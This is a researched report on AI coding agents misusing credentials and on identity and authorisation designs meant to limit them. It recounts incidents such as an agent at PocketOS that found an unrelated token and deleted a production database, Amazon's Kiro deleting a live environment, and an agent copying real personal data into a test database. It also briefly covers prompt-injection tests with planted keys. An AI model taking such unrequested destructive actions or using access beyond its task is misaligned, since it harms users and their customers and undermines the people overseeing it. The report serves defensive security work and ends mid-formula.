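| CARI, 2026 (experiment) | Synthetic keys on the victims' machines, in two of ten attacks | The repair needed neither key | The attacker ran the service that the agent was testing | Yes for those two attacks; the other eight require limits on commands |

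## Damage done by agents that nobody attacked

An agent can also do damage without an attacker, while trying to finish the job its user gave it. Filters that look for planted text can't catch this, because there is none. The best documented case is the deletion of PocketOS's production database in April 2026, because the founder and the hosting company both published detailed accounts.

### PocketOS

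Car rental companies use PocketOS's software to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting provider. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent from the company Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. The founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, described what followed:

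1. The agent ran into a login problem, which Crane calls a credential mismatch.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of disk storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services.
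4. It sent Railway one request to delete the volume, with the token attached. Railway carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and the backups that PocketOS relied on disappeared with it.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping PocketOS's customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The missing data came back on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored it from its disaster backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive's first contact with Crane. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than the first reports suggested.

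Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume. This answer, which Crane calls a confession, is weaker evidence than that word suggests, because a model asked to explain an action writes a plausible explanation from the record available to it, and that explanation may not match what caused the action.

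The agent also said that it had broken its safety rules. The rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Any developer would have understood the point of the rule, but its wording did not cover a request to Railway, which is not a git command. This supports Crane's conclusion that instructions in a prompt are only advice, and that the token system and the service have to enforce the limits.

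### A found token and the user's own login

Later accounts disagree about how the agent got its access. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* describes an agent that was allowed to work with production-level access. Freedom of the Press Foundation writes that the developer gave the model access to production, and Railway's chief executive, in a statement to ABC News, referred to an AI "granted" a token with full permissions. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, instead writes that the agent found an AWS key and then looked for the backups.

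Crane's post and Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), agree on the essentials. The credential was a Railway token, which the agent found in a file on the user's machine. Each side had reason to blame the other, so their agreement is good evidence. Smith's version appears in an interview with the head of AppViewX, a security vendor. The article argues that the vendor's product would have flagged the AWS key or stopped the deletion before it reached AWS. But the request went to Railway, so the argument depends on an AWS key that neither Crane nor Railway mentions.

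The agent used a token it had found in a file, not a login someone had given it for the staging task. It could open the file because it ran with the user's file access, and Railway accepted the token as it would have from any other holder. Giving the agent a narrower login would therefore have changed nothing as long as it could still read that file. The PocketOS case shows that an agent may search for a credential nobody gave it and then use it. It provides little evidence about how an agent behaves with a login its user has deliberately given it.

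The token's access was, however, almost as broad as that of full personal credentials. Abdelwahab, who works in developer relations at Railway, writes that the token was account-scoped, so it gave access to everything in the account across all its workspaces. Crane says that PocketOS did not know this and would never have stored the token if it had.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offers tokens for a single workspace or a single project, which users can restrict further to one environment, though he concedes that the broadest token was the easiest to create. Both seem partly right, because the narrower tokens limit where the holder can act, but Abdelwahab mentions none that permits only changes to web addresses. If Crane's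 token was for managing production addresses, it had to work in production, so even a project token might have been able to delete the same volume.

### What Railway expected of its callers

Abdelwahab writes that Railway's API, which programs use to send it requests, "honored it the same way it would for a CLI command", meaning a command sent from a command-line program. Railway already delayed deletions made in its web dashboard by 48 hours so that users could change their minds, but deletions made through the API were immediate.

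So Railway had put the safeguard where it expected people to make mistakes, and left it out where it expected prewritten scripts. The agent used the route meant for scripts and made an error of judgement. The trust mismatch can therefore also arise when a service assumes it is dealing with a predictable program rather than a careful person, because an agent is neither. Abdelwahab comes close to this point when he observes that a person knows production and staging are different even when the API treats them alike, while an agent often doesn't, and that the assumptions behind the API "are getting stretched".

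The gap in Railway's API was not new, so the company had a reason to present the deletion as a new kind of problem. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, describes how another customer lost a volume around 13 April through the same API request. An employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. That customer's deletion may not have involved an agent.

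By 1 May, Railway (2026) had extended the 48-hour delay to the API. The delay helps no matter who makes the mistake or how broad their token is, so it may well be the easiest protection against this kind of accident. It cannot help when an agent discloses data, because nobody can take back a copy.

### Two DROP TABLE commands

In the PocketOS case, the damage exposed the agent's excess access. Usually nothing goes wrong, and such access goes unnoticed. For example, Salomon and colleagues describe three developers on one team at an unnamed company who had turned off their coding agents' approval prompts because they interrupted work. The developers' environments also contained credentials that gave access to production databases.

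During ordinary debugging, two of the agents issued DROP TABLE commands, which delete a whole table, on production systems. Both commands targeted scratch tables that the developer had just created and meant to rebuild. The company reviewed the commands, found that they matched the intended work and that no production data was lost, and did not class them as security incidents.

The developers wanted speed, and the agents deleted only what they were supposed to delete, but the controls had no part in that outcome. The credentials let the agents drop a table of customer records as easily as a scratch table, and nothing between the agent and the database distinguished the two before the command ran. The developers depended entirely on the agents to choose the right target, which an agent at PocketOS failed to do.

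Salomon and colleagues therefore want security teams to treat the arrangement as the vulnerability, and to keep it on record until somebody narrows the access, adds a check or formally accepts the risk. If a team closes the case after finding a command harmless, the next agent will have the same access. Blocking a single command would not be enough, because a different task could lead the agent to a different harmful action.

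They reconstructed the case from agent settings, session records, database logs and the review, but have not released this material because it is confidential. The case shows that the arrangement existed in one team, and they say it is not an estimate of how common such events are.

### The Kiro outage

An outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, is better evidence than PocketOS about agents that work with the access of the person who started them. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report, relies on four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to examine their cloud costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees told Rosner-Uddin that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the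 operator and gave them the same permissions. They also said the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers enquired about it, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected".

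If Amazon is right about the scale, the headline is wrong, since a cost-reporting tool in one region is a small part of AWS. But Amazon's reply repeats the argument about access. An engineer had more access than anyone had intended, and the agent inherited it and used it to do something nobody wanted. The misconfigured role gave the agent more effective authority than its mandate called for.

Amazon mainly disputes whether the agent made any difference. This objection is serious because an engineer with the same role could have deleted the same environment. If people and agents were equally likely to do so, the lesson would be least privilege, which engineers have known since 1975. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

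However, an engineer who set out to make a modest change seems unlikely to choose to delete a live system and rebuild it. Amazon did not deny in its reply that Kiro chose this. Its remedy also suggests that it saw more than a permissions error. Besides correcting the role, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which adds a second human judgement at the point where the agent had acted on its own.

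In both the Kiro and PocketOS cases, nobody had realised how much the credential allowed, and that may matter more than who was to blame. People seldom use access they don't know they have, so excess permissions can exist for years without causing harm. But an agent that tries whatever might solve its problem can discover those permissions by using them.

### Passwords that leaked during ordinary work

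An agent can also leak credentials by mistake. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar report from November, describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead read all the variables on the computer and leaked live credentials, including production passwords and tokens for a personnel system. The assistant had repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions.

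TechRadar's tags for the article include NordLayer, a security vendor, and its product AI Scout, so the story probably comes from the vendor. There seems to be no independent account. The mechanism is believable, because a coding agent normally receives its user's environment variables when it starts. But the case has much less support than PocketOS, where two opposed parties confirmed the main facts.

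The head of AppViewX tells a similar story in Smith's article. Someone asked an agent to "create a sample database for testing purposes". The agent found a key for remote logins, connected to a server, and copied real production data, including personal information, into a test database that the whole team could see. This is again a vendor's anecdote about an unnamed company, but it illustrates well how an agent can cause harm by following an instruction too literally. The agent delivered a sample database, and nobody had told it not to use real data.

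The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports a systematic search by the security company Apiiro, which found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public GitHub repositories. To make approval prompts bearable, Claude Code lets a user approve a command and ask not to see the prompt again. It then saves the command, along with any password in it, in a file that can end up on GitHub with the rest of the project. The harness stored the secret and the agent need not have gone beyond its task, so the figure reflects careless storage more than agents' judgement.

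In a second count, reported in The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026), an organisation called Glow found over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organisations in public repositories, where they had ended up during AI-assisted code reviews. Both counts cover only leaks that became public on GitHub, but they do not depend on victims reporting them, so they are better evidence that such leaks are widespread.

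### How often agents exceed their task

Salomon and colleagues cite two studies, by Qu and colleagues (2026) and Kozak and colleagues (2025), as reporting that agents took insecure actions, or harmless ones outside the task, during ordinary coding work. Studies are needed to measure how often this happens because they can include uneventful runs as well as failures.

The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Goel's agent went outside its task in every run of the environment-variable test, while the agents that Kaya and colleagues tested rarely used the planted administrator credential. Much of that gap arose because the agents in Kaya's study seldom came across the credential.

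For an accident like the one at PocketOS, several things have to happen in the same task. As a rough model, the probability is

P(obstacle) × P(finds a usable credential) × P(uses it) × P(the action does damage)

where each factor assumes that the earlier events have happened. An experiment that plants a credential in plain view sets the second factor close to 1. On a real machine, that factor depends on what the developer has left lying around, and the last factor depends on how much the credential allows. Better models may reduce the third factor, but they may also raise the second, because they are better at searching. Nobody seems to have measured all four in ordinary use.

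### What publicised incidents can show

The PocketOS case is a single well-documented incident, and it proves that a leading model with written safety rules can go looking for a token in unrelated files. Before it, a developer could have believed otherwise. The case also showed which controls had failed, in enough detail for Railway to change its API within about a week.

Incidents are much worse evidence of frequency. Suppose the press reports ten serious accidents in a year in which agents run a billion tasks. To get the accident rate, one also has to know what share of accidents becomes public:

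rate = reported accidents ÷ (share that becomes public × number of tasks)

The answer depends almost entirely on that share, which nobody knows. The table uses illustrative numbers for a company whose agents run 250,000 tasks a year.

| Share of accidents that becomes public | Accidents in total | Rate per task | What the company should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 1 in 10 million | One accident in 40 years |
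| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Five accidents in two years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 250 accidents a year |

The same ten news stories fit all three rows, but the share of incidents that reach the news is probably small. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, while the other Railway customer's loss stayed on a support forum. The two DROP TABLE commands would have stayed in one company's logs if a vendor had not wanted an example. Vendors also choose examples that suit their products, and an angry customer is similarly selective. Crane's post lists several earlier complaints about Cursor and calls them a pattern, but anyone who searches for complaints about a popular product will find some.

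Companies also influence the record. Fortune (2026), citing CNBC, reports that an internal Amazon document about outages originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was removed before staff met to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that its cause was unrelated to AI, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. Outsiders can't tell from these accounts how many of the outages should count as AI incidents.

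Even when every collection includes a case, they may describe it differently. The AI Incident Database records that Railway helped PocketOS recover its data. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports "significant data loss" and the deletion of all backups. Someone counting permanent losses could get a different total from each.

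Such collections also can't show whether agents are more dangerous than the people whose access they use. Engineers deleted production databases by mistake long before coding agents existed, and collections of AI incidents exclude those cases by design. A fair comparison needs the number of accidents per task for agents and for people doing similar work with similar access. Amazon reviews its operational failures and, according to the Financial Times, closely tracks how many of its developers use AI tools each week, so it can probably make that comparison better than most. Publishing the figures would let others check its statement that mistakes are no more common with AI.

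## Giving the agent an identity of its own

A company can compare its agents' accidents with its engineers' only if its records show whether an agent or an engineer acted. When Dana's agent runs on her credentials, the code host's records don't distinguish the agent's actions from hers. The usual remedy is to give the agent its own identity and include both Dana's name and the agent's in every request.

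### How two tokens become one

OAuth token exchange, the standard that Jones and colleagues wrote, can produce a token that contains both names. The exchange takes place at an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, which in a company is usually part of the login system. For Dana's repair it would work like this:

1. Dana signs in, and the login system issues a token that represents her. This is the subject token.
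2. The agent has a separate credential that proves its own identity. This is the actor token.
3. The harness sends both to the authorisation server and states which service the agent wants to use, and with what scope.
4. The server checks both tokens and applies the company's policy on whether this agent may act for Dana. It can refuse, or grant a different scope from the one requested.
5. If the server agrees, it issues a new token with Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor. The agent presents this token to the code host.

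The new token might contain these fields, with invented values:

```
{
  "sub":   "dana",
  "act":   { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
  "aud":   "code-host",
  "scope": "billing-repo:write",
  "exp":   1796137200
}
```

The expiry field counts seconds from the start of 1970, and this value means 15:00 UTC on 1 December 2026. The audience field, "aud", limits the token to the code host. The authorisation server normally signs the token, so the code host can detect any change to a field.

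| Field | What the code host can log | What it can refuse | What it can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (sub) | Dana authorised the work | Anything Dana herself may not do | All access that depends on Dana, for example when she leaves |
| Actor (act) | This agent made the request | Operations that the company closes to agents | This agent's access, without locking Dana out |
| Scope | The agent had permission to write to one repository | Requests for the other 39 repositories | Nothing separately, since a narrower scope needs a new token |
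| Expiry (exp) | When the permission ends | Any request after 15:00 | Nothing, because access ends by itself |

Revocation takes more than deleting the agent's credential at the login system. Jones and colleagues describe the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the input tokens and the output token. If an administrator cancels the agent's credential at 14:10, the token above may keep working until 15:00, unless the code host blocks the actor by name or the company has its own way of passing on the cancellation. A short token lifetime limits this delay, and in the standard's example the new token lasts one minute.

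A token exchange doesn't always produce a token that names both the user and the agent. The actor token is optional, and even when the harness sends one, the server's policy determines whether the issued token names the agent. If it doesn't, the agent is still impersonating the user.

A request that covers several services can also obtain more access than anyone wanted. If the harness asks for reading and writing at both the code host and the database, the standard treats this as a request for every combination:

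{read, write} × {code host, database} = 4 permissions

One of the four lets the agent write to the database, even if it only needed to read data. Asking for a separate token for each service avoids this.

On Dana's laptop, the weak point is the two credentials that go into the exchange. If the agent's commands can read the subject token, the agent may be able to skip the exchange and act as Dana. If other programs can read the agent's credential, they can pose as the agent. Dana can too, and could then blame the agent for something she did herself. A company that wants the two names to count as evidence should keep both credentials where the laptop's programs can't read them, such as on a separate server that carries out the exchange.

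### A second agent working for the first

Suppose Dana's agent hands the running of the tests to another agent. The other agent's token places one actor inside another:

```
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-agent-3",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent-7" }
  }
}
```

The outer actor, test-agent-3, is making the request, and the inner actor passed the work to it. Dana remains the subject throughout. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) sets out these rules and proposes recording actors the same way across different kinds of token.

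McGuinness would also require each actor's name to come with the system where it is valid, since two companies may each have a coding-agent-7. Another field, which is recommended, classifies the actor, for example as an AI agent. Dana's company would need that field to enforce a rule such as "no agents on the production database". If the field is missing, a service with such rules should apply its stricter policy for unknown actors.

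The inner names are weaker evidence than the outer one because the server that issues a token may carry them over from a previous token without authenticating those agents itself. In a companion draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, each agent signs its own step and the signatures form a linked chain. Another IETF draft also has agents sign their steps, but adds a choice of how much of the chain to disclose. Such signatures would be of little use between companies unless their services supported the same design.

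Even a complete chain does not ensure that each agent gets less access than the one that started it. South lists this as an unsolved problem, because agents that start other agents create complex chains with no clear mechanism for narrowing the scope at each step. The test agent probably only needs to read one repository, but the nested token would be just as valid if its scope let that agent write to all 40.

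### The OpenID Foundation's proposal

South's October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation makes the general case for tokens like these. Under its proposal, an agent would prove what its user had delegated to it instead of impersonating the user. One check would confirm the identity of the agent's software, and another would establish who the user is and which permissions the user meant to delegate.

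South does not think this requires replacing the existing OAuth framework, which works well while an agent stays within one organisation's systems and its user is present. The framework may fall short when an agent crosses between organisations, keeps working after its user has left, or works for several people at once. For example, a coding agent in a team's chat channel might take requests from both Dana and Sam, whose permissions differ. According to South, no popular protocol supports such an agent. The tokens described above can name only one subject.

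The paper also advises services to let a central authorisation server decide access rather than write their own access logic. If each vendor builds a proprietary identity system for agents, developers will have to integrate each system separately, and each will have its own weaknesses. WorkOS, which sells login software, supported South's time on the paper, so its emphasis on identity is unsurprising. But the accountability problem it describes is real, as the 14:03 query on Dana's database shows.

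### Separate accounts and workload identities

A company can identify an agent without a two-name token by giving it a separate account or a workload identity. A workload identity is a credential that a computing platform issues to a running program after checking what the program is and where it runs.

| Arrangement | Identifies the person? | Identifies the agent? | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
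| Token with user and agent | Yes | Yes | Services that read the actor field |
| Separate account | Only if the company records who is responsible for each task | Yes, but often not which running copy | Almost any service that has accounts |
| Workload identity | No | Yes, and it can distinguish running copies | Systems that accept such credentials |

A separate account is the easiest option to introduce, because the service doesn't have to support anything new. It suits a coding agent that doesn't work for a particular person, such as one that updates the company's software packages every night. The agent's changes appear under its own name, and an administrator can disable the account without affecting any developer.

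A separate identity works less well when several people direct the agent. If Dana and Sam both send it tasks, the code host records the same name for both, and the account needs enough access for either person's tasks, which brings back the problem of shared accounts.

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that a rushed team connects through an existing service account with broad permissions. The agent places orders without competitive bidding, renews contracts at outdated prices and changes suppliers' bank details. Auditors flag the orders two weeks later. The account has no named sponsor, so the company can see which account placed the orders but not who is responsible for the agent. Teams do reuse existing accounts when they are in a hurry, and naming an owner for each agent takes little effort.

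Workload identities avoid another weakness of separate accounts, the long-lived key stored in a file. Under SPIFFE, a widely used standard for programs in data centres, the platform gives each program a short-lived credential and renews it while the program runs. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, names SPIFFE and OAuth as existing ways for companies to identify their agents. It adds that many agents run only briefly and should have equally short-lived credentials. Workload identities suit coding agents in the cloud or in a build system, where the platform starts the program and so can identify it.

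Dana's laptop has no such platform by default. Her operating system runs the harness, the test suite and her other programs under one account, so a credential tied to that account would cover all of them. NIST's post criticises this way of deploying agents, partly because it makes it hard to keep a central register of agents. But the post also predicts that people will keep running agents locally, and suggests using a hardened harness or a tightly controlled container. A container that the company manages could have its own workload identity.

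Even a perfect workload identity only establishes which program is running. If planted text takes over Dana's agent, the agent is still the same program and will pass the same check.

These arrangements can be combined. McGuinness lists workload credentials among those an authorisation server can accept as the actor token, so a coding agent in the cloud could prove its identity with one and receive a token that identifies both the agent and Dana. That is probably the best choice for a hosted agent that works for one person at a time. For an agent on a laptop, a separate account at the code host may be the most a company can easily manage today. The company would record who owns the account so that Dana can't approve her own agent's changes.

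### Services that ignore the actor

A service that doesn't support the actor field can accept a two-name token, read only the subject and record the request as Dana's. Because this causes no visible error, the company may believe it can tell its agents from its staff until it finds only Dana's name in the log during an investigation.

McGuinness recommends that services check the combination of subject and actor before allowing sensitive requests, but doesn't require this on every request. The draft also leaves each company to decide which agents may act for which people. It would let services advertise that they support the actor field, and a cautious login system could then refuse to issue delegated tokens for services that don't.

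Some credentials, such as the password to Dana's production database, have no field for naming an actor. Many services use opaque tokens, random strings that mean nothing until the service looks them up. McGuinness's proposal covers these only through an optional form of look-up. When an MCP server sits between the agent and a service, the agent's name may reach the server but not the service.

Agents that operate a browser skip the token exchange. When Dana signs in to a website, the site gives her browser a session cookie, and the browser sends the same cookie whether she or the agent clicks. South writes that such agents bypass the access controls built for programs, and that protecting the open web from "lockdown" will require robust ways to authenticate them. The white paper describes this as a future challenge but leaves browser agents outside its main scope.

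The problem is harder for consumer websites than for employers, because a shop can't choose which agent its customers use. NIST's post reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for signing in without passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, though this work is at an early stage. The post argues that people will keep sharing their own credentials unless the secure method is also easy. Even an easy method may not be enough for an agent's maker who expects the site to block any agent that identifies itself, which was the issue between Amazon and Perplexity.

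### Which standards are ready

Token exchange has been a finished standard since 2020. A company can use it inside its own systems, where it controls both the login system and the services. Much of what the company would need to identify agents across companies exists only as Internet-Drafts, the IETF's working documents. Each version of a draft is valid for at most six months, so an expired version may have been abandoned or replaced by a newer one.

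The most general draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), sets out how existing standards apply to agents and where the gaps are. The IETF's working group on workload identity adopted it, and by September a working-group version had replaced the original, so the original now appears as expired.

McGuinness's actor profile has less support. McGuinness published it in April 2026 as an individual draft, without the backing of a working group, and that version expired on 1 November. The profile classifies actors using vocabulary from another draft, the IETF's *OAuth Entity Profiles* (2026).

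The identity-assertion grant is closer to practical use, because it builds on the single sign-on that companies already have. Dana probably signs in to the code host through her employer's login system, which the code host trusts to identify her. The grant extends that trust to programs. The harness exchanges proof of Dana's sign-in for a signed statement meant for the code host. The code host's authorisation server then accepts the statement and issues an access token. Dana doesn't have to create a personal token and leave it on her disk, and her employer can control which applications get access.

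Parecki (2026) announced version 04 of the grant in May, with changes based on feedback from several organisations already building parts of it. That version was due to expire on 22 November. A working group supports the grant, but the grant alone doesn't define how to identify an agent. It permits an actor token as input and, as McGuinness explains, leaves the checking of that token and the resulting actor field to other specifications. Even if companies adopt the grant widely, some of their services could therefore still identify only Dana and the application she used.

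A related draft preserves identity information when a request passes from one organisation's systems to another's. The IETF (2026) asked for final comments by 11 May, before deciding whether to make it a proposed standard. The draft covers the user's identity, and McGuinness intends the actor profile to supply the agent's.

The US government's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues at NIST asked for views on a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), NIST intends to develop a practical guide in its laboratories, using products already on the market. The project is about agents in enterprises, so it would probably do little for websites that receive unknown shopping agents.

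The concept paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to a conference session description, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST followed its August post with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October, and has also released a summary of the comments. But in mid-November, the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the project as "potential" and invited further comments on a rolling basis. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.) Companies that want to identify their agents now will have to do so without the guide. NIST (2026) did finalise its related guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse in September.

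### A named agent with all of Dana's access

Nothing in token exchange prevents Dana's company from issuing a token like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "dana",
  "act":   { "sub": "coding-agent-7" },
  "scope": "everything-dana-can-do",
  "exp":   1803909600
}
```

The token lasts about 90 days. Every service that reads the actor field would correctly attribute the agent's requests to the agent. But the agent could still reach everything Dana can, so the expected loss in the illustrative model from "How far one compromise reaches" would be 5.4 units, the same as if the agent had no identity of its own.

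Revoking the agent's access sooner can reduce the loss if the damage takes time. Suppose a hijacked agent copies one repository every three minutes, so copying all 40 takes two hours. If the security team sees the agent's name on the requests and blocks it after 30 minutes, the attacker gets ten repositories. If the requests appear to come from Dana and the team needs another hour to find out otherwise, the attacker gets 30. But revocation comes too late when the damage is immediate, as it was at PocketOS.

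Identifying the agent does let a service treat it differently from the user. The production database could deny agents access to customer data while still allowing Dana in, if it accepts tokens with an actor field and somebody writes the rule. The company also has to remove Dana's old credentials from places where the agent can read them. NIST's post warns that even an agent with strictly limited access may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access.

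## Limiting the agent's access to the task

Dana's repair needs one repository and a test run, for about an hour. Her company can try to limit the agent to that by giving it a narrower credential, keeping it away from her other keys, routing its requests through a broker, or requiring her approval for actions that are hard to undo. Each measure prevents different harms, so a company that relies on only one will leave large gaps in its protection.

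### A credential for one repository and one hour

Suppose the company's login system gives the agent a token that can read and write the billing repository until 15:00. Anyone who copies the token can access one repository for the rest of the hour, instead of 40 for 90 days. The agent can't use it to reach the database, even if planted text or its own misjudgement leads it to try. The agent can still delete every file in the repository or add a security hole to the fix, because the token has to permit writing.

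A token can only be as narrow as the permissions the service offers. Dana's code host may let her grant write access to a whole repository but not to just two specific files. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) proposes that a user's request should implicitly authorise only the operations it calls for. A request to transfer $100 to Bob would authorise only that transfer, whereas OAuth would permit transfers in general.

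Choosing the narrowest of the available scopes is also harder than it looks. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, built a system that does it by calculation. MiniScope takes from each service's public documentation a list of the API methods that each scope permits. When a user makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the calls it intends to make, and a solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan:

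minimise the sum of cost(v) × x(v), so that at least one chosen scope permits each planned call

Here x(v) is 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(v) is the number of methods that v permits. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can permit more methods than necessary. Suppose a plan has two calls, and the narrowest scope for each permits eight methods, with no overlap. Together those scopes permit 16 methods, so a third scope that covers both calls and permits only 12 is better. Such choices are common in Google Calendar, where 24 of the 37 methods can each be authorised in more than one way.

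MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scope the agent doesn't already have. The user can grant it once, for the session, or permanently. MiniScope holds the user's real credentials without giving them to the agent, and it checks every call against the scopes the user granted.

Zhu and colleagues tested the solver on synthetic requests for ten real applications. When they asked leading models of 2025 to choose the scopes instead, the models found the best set in 70–83% of cases, while two open models did so in only 20–34%. They also ran the solver on connectors that ChatGPT and Claude offered, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector asked for scopes that permitted 50 methods, some of which modify or delete email, when 32 would have covered the read-only tools it advertised.

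MiniScope's solver minimises access for the agent's plan, which may differ from the user's request. If planted text adds a deletion to the plan, the solver finds the narrowest scope that allows deletion, and the user has to notice and refuse it. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope also does not protect against misuse within a scope the user has already granted.

Sometimes a task has no single narrowest set of scopes, because two sets may each be enough while neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds this for roughly 30–33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's office services, but for only 3.2% of tasks in Google's catalogue. The tasks came from the structure of the catalogues, so the rates in real use may differ. MiniScope's rule does pick one of the sets, but by default it ranks scopes by how few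 methods they allow, so a scope with three destructive methods would rank ahead of one with ten harmless ones.

### Moving the agent away from the user's keys

A one-hour token achieves little if Dana's 90-day token is still on the same disk. The agent at PocketOS did its damage with a token from an unrelated file. The surest way to prevent this is to run the agent on a separate machine that has never held Dana's credentials and contains only the repository, test data and the one-hour token.

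A sandbox on the laptop is easier to introduce but gives the agent access to more. The settings OpenAI published in May 2026 for its own staff's use of Codex are a good example of what a careful company does.

| Setting | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Codex runs only in a read-only mode or one that can write to the workspace, with the development directory added automatically | Changes to the rest of the machine from inside the sandbox | Changes to every project in that directory |
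| A proxy allows expected sites, blocks others such as pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones | Sending data to an unknown server | Anything the allowed sites accept, and connections to programs on the laptop itself |
| The operating system's keyring stores Codex's own login and its tokens for MCP servers | Reading those credentials from a plain file | Actions that Codex takes with those credentials, and any other keys on the disk |
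| Common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval | Unnecessary prompts | Use of the logins those commands have saved |

Administrators set the sandbox and network requirements, and staff cannot override them. This is better than letting each developer choose, because developers who find prompts annoying tend to turn them off.

The last row of the table matters because commands that only read data can still lead an agent to another credential. One of OpenAI's example rules allows any command that begins with "kubectl get", which inspects Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers. With a role that permits it, the same command can also print passwords stored there. OpenAI published only examples, so it may well block that elsewhere. Another rule lets Codex view pull requests through GitHub's command-line program. On Dana's laptop, that program would use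 her saved login, so the agent could read pull requests in all 40 repositories.

OpenAI's published settings don't include a separate credential for each task. *Coding Agent Sandboxes Don't Solve Credential Authorization*, an article by the authorisation vendor Permit.io, points out that a fully isolated agent with a broad GitHub token still has a lot of authority. Permit.io sells a remedy, but the point is sound because a sandbox limits what a command can do to the laptop, and the damage to Dana's database would happen on another computer.

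### Hidden secrets and what the broker will do

A broker, such as the proxy that Anthropic's cloud uses for GitHub, holds the secret and attaches it to the agent's requests. If a broker holds Dana's database password, planted text can't get the agent to reveal it, and a thief can't use it from another computer.

But the database still receives a valid password with whatever the agent asked for. If Dana's agent asks the broker to delete the customer table and the broker relays every query, the database deletes the table. Let C be everything that the credential permits and B everything that the broker agrees to relay. The agent's effective authority through the broker is

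B ∩ C

If the broker relays every request, B is the same as C, the access the agent would have if it held the password itself. Only rules about individual requests make B smaller.

Software for building agents often lacks rules about how an agent may use each tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) finds that three agent frameworks control which tools an agent can use but by default don't authorise the values in each call. An agent with permission to use a database tool could therefore send it any query.

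*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares ten existing arrangements and finds a similar division. Credential brokers kept secrets from the agent to varying degrees, but none tied the user's approval to a particular operation. Delegation schemes recorded more of what the user had approved but left the agent with a reusable credential. The comparison probably favors Yu and colleagues' own design, since they worked from public documentation and chose the criteria themselves while proposing a rival. Even so, hiding a secret from an agent is different from limiting how the secret can be used.

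### SUDP: approval for one operation

SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, lets a user approve one use of a secret without giving the agent the secret. If Dana required this for pushing the repair, it would work as follows:

1. The agent makes its usual call to the code host, with a placeholder where the token would go.
2. The software that intercepts the call turns it into a standard description: push this commit to this branch of the billing repository, once, before 14:30. The custodian, a broker that holds the token in encrypted form, adds a random value that works only once.
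3. Dana's phone displays the description. If she agrees, she approves it with a passkey, a login key that her device protects.
4. The custodian checks her signature against the description. If anyone has changed the branch or the commit since she approved it, the check fails.
5. The custodian unlocks the token, makes the call and returns only the result to the agent.

The signature covers

H(label, r, H(o))

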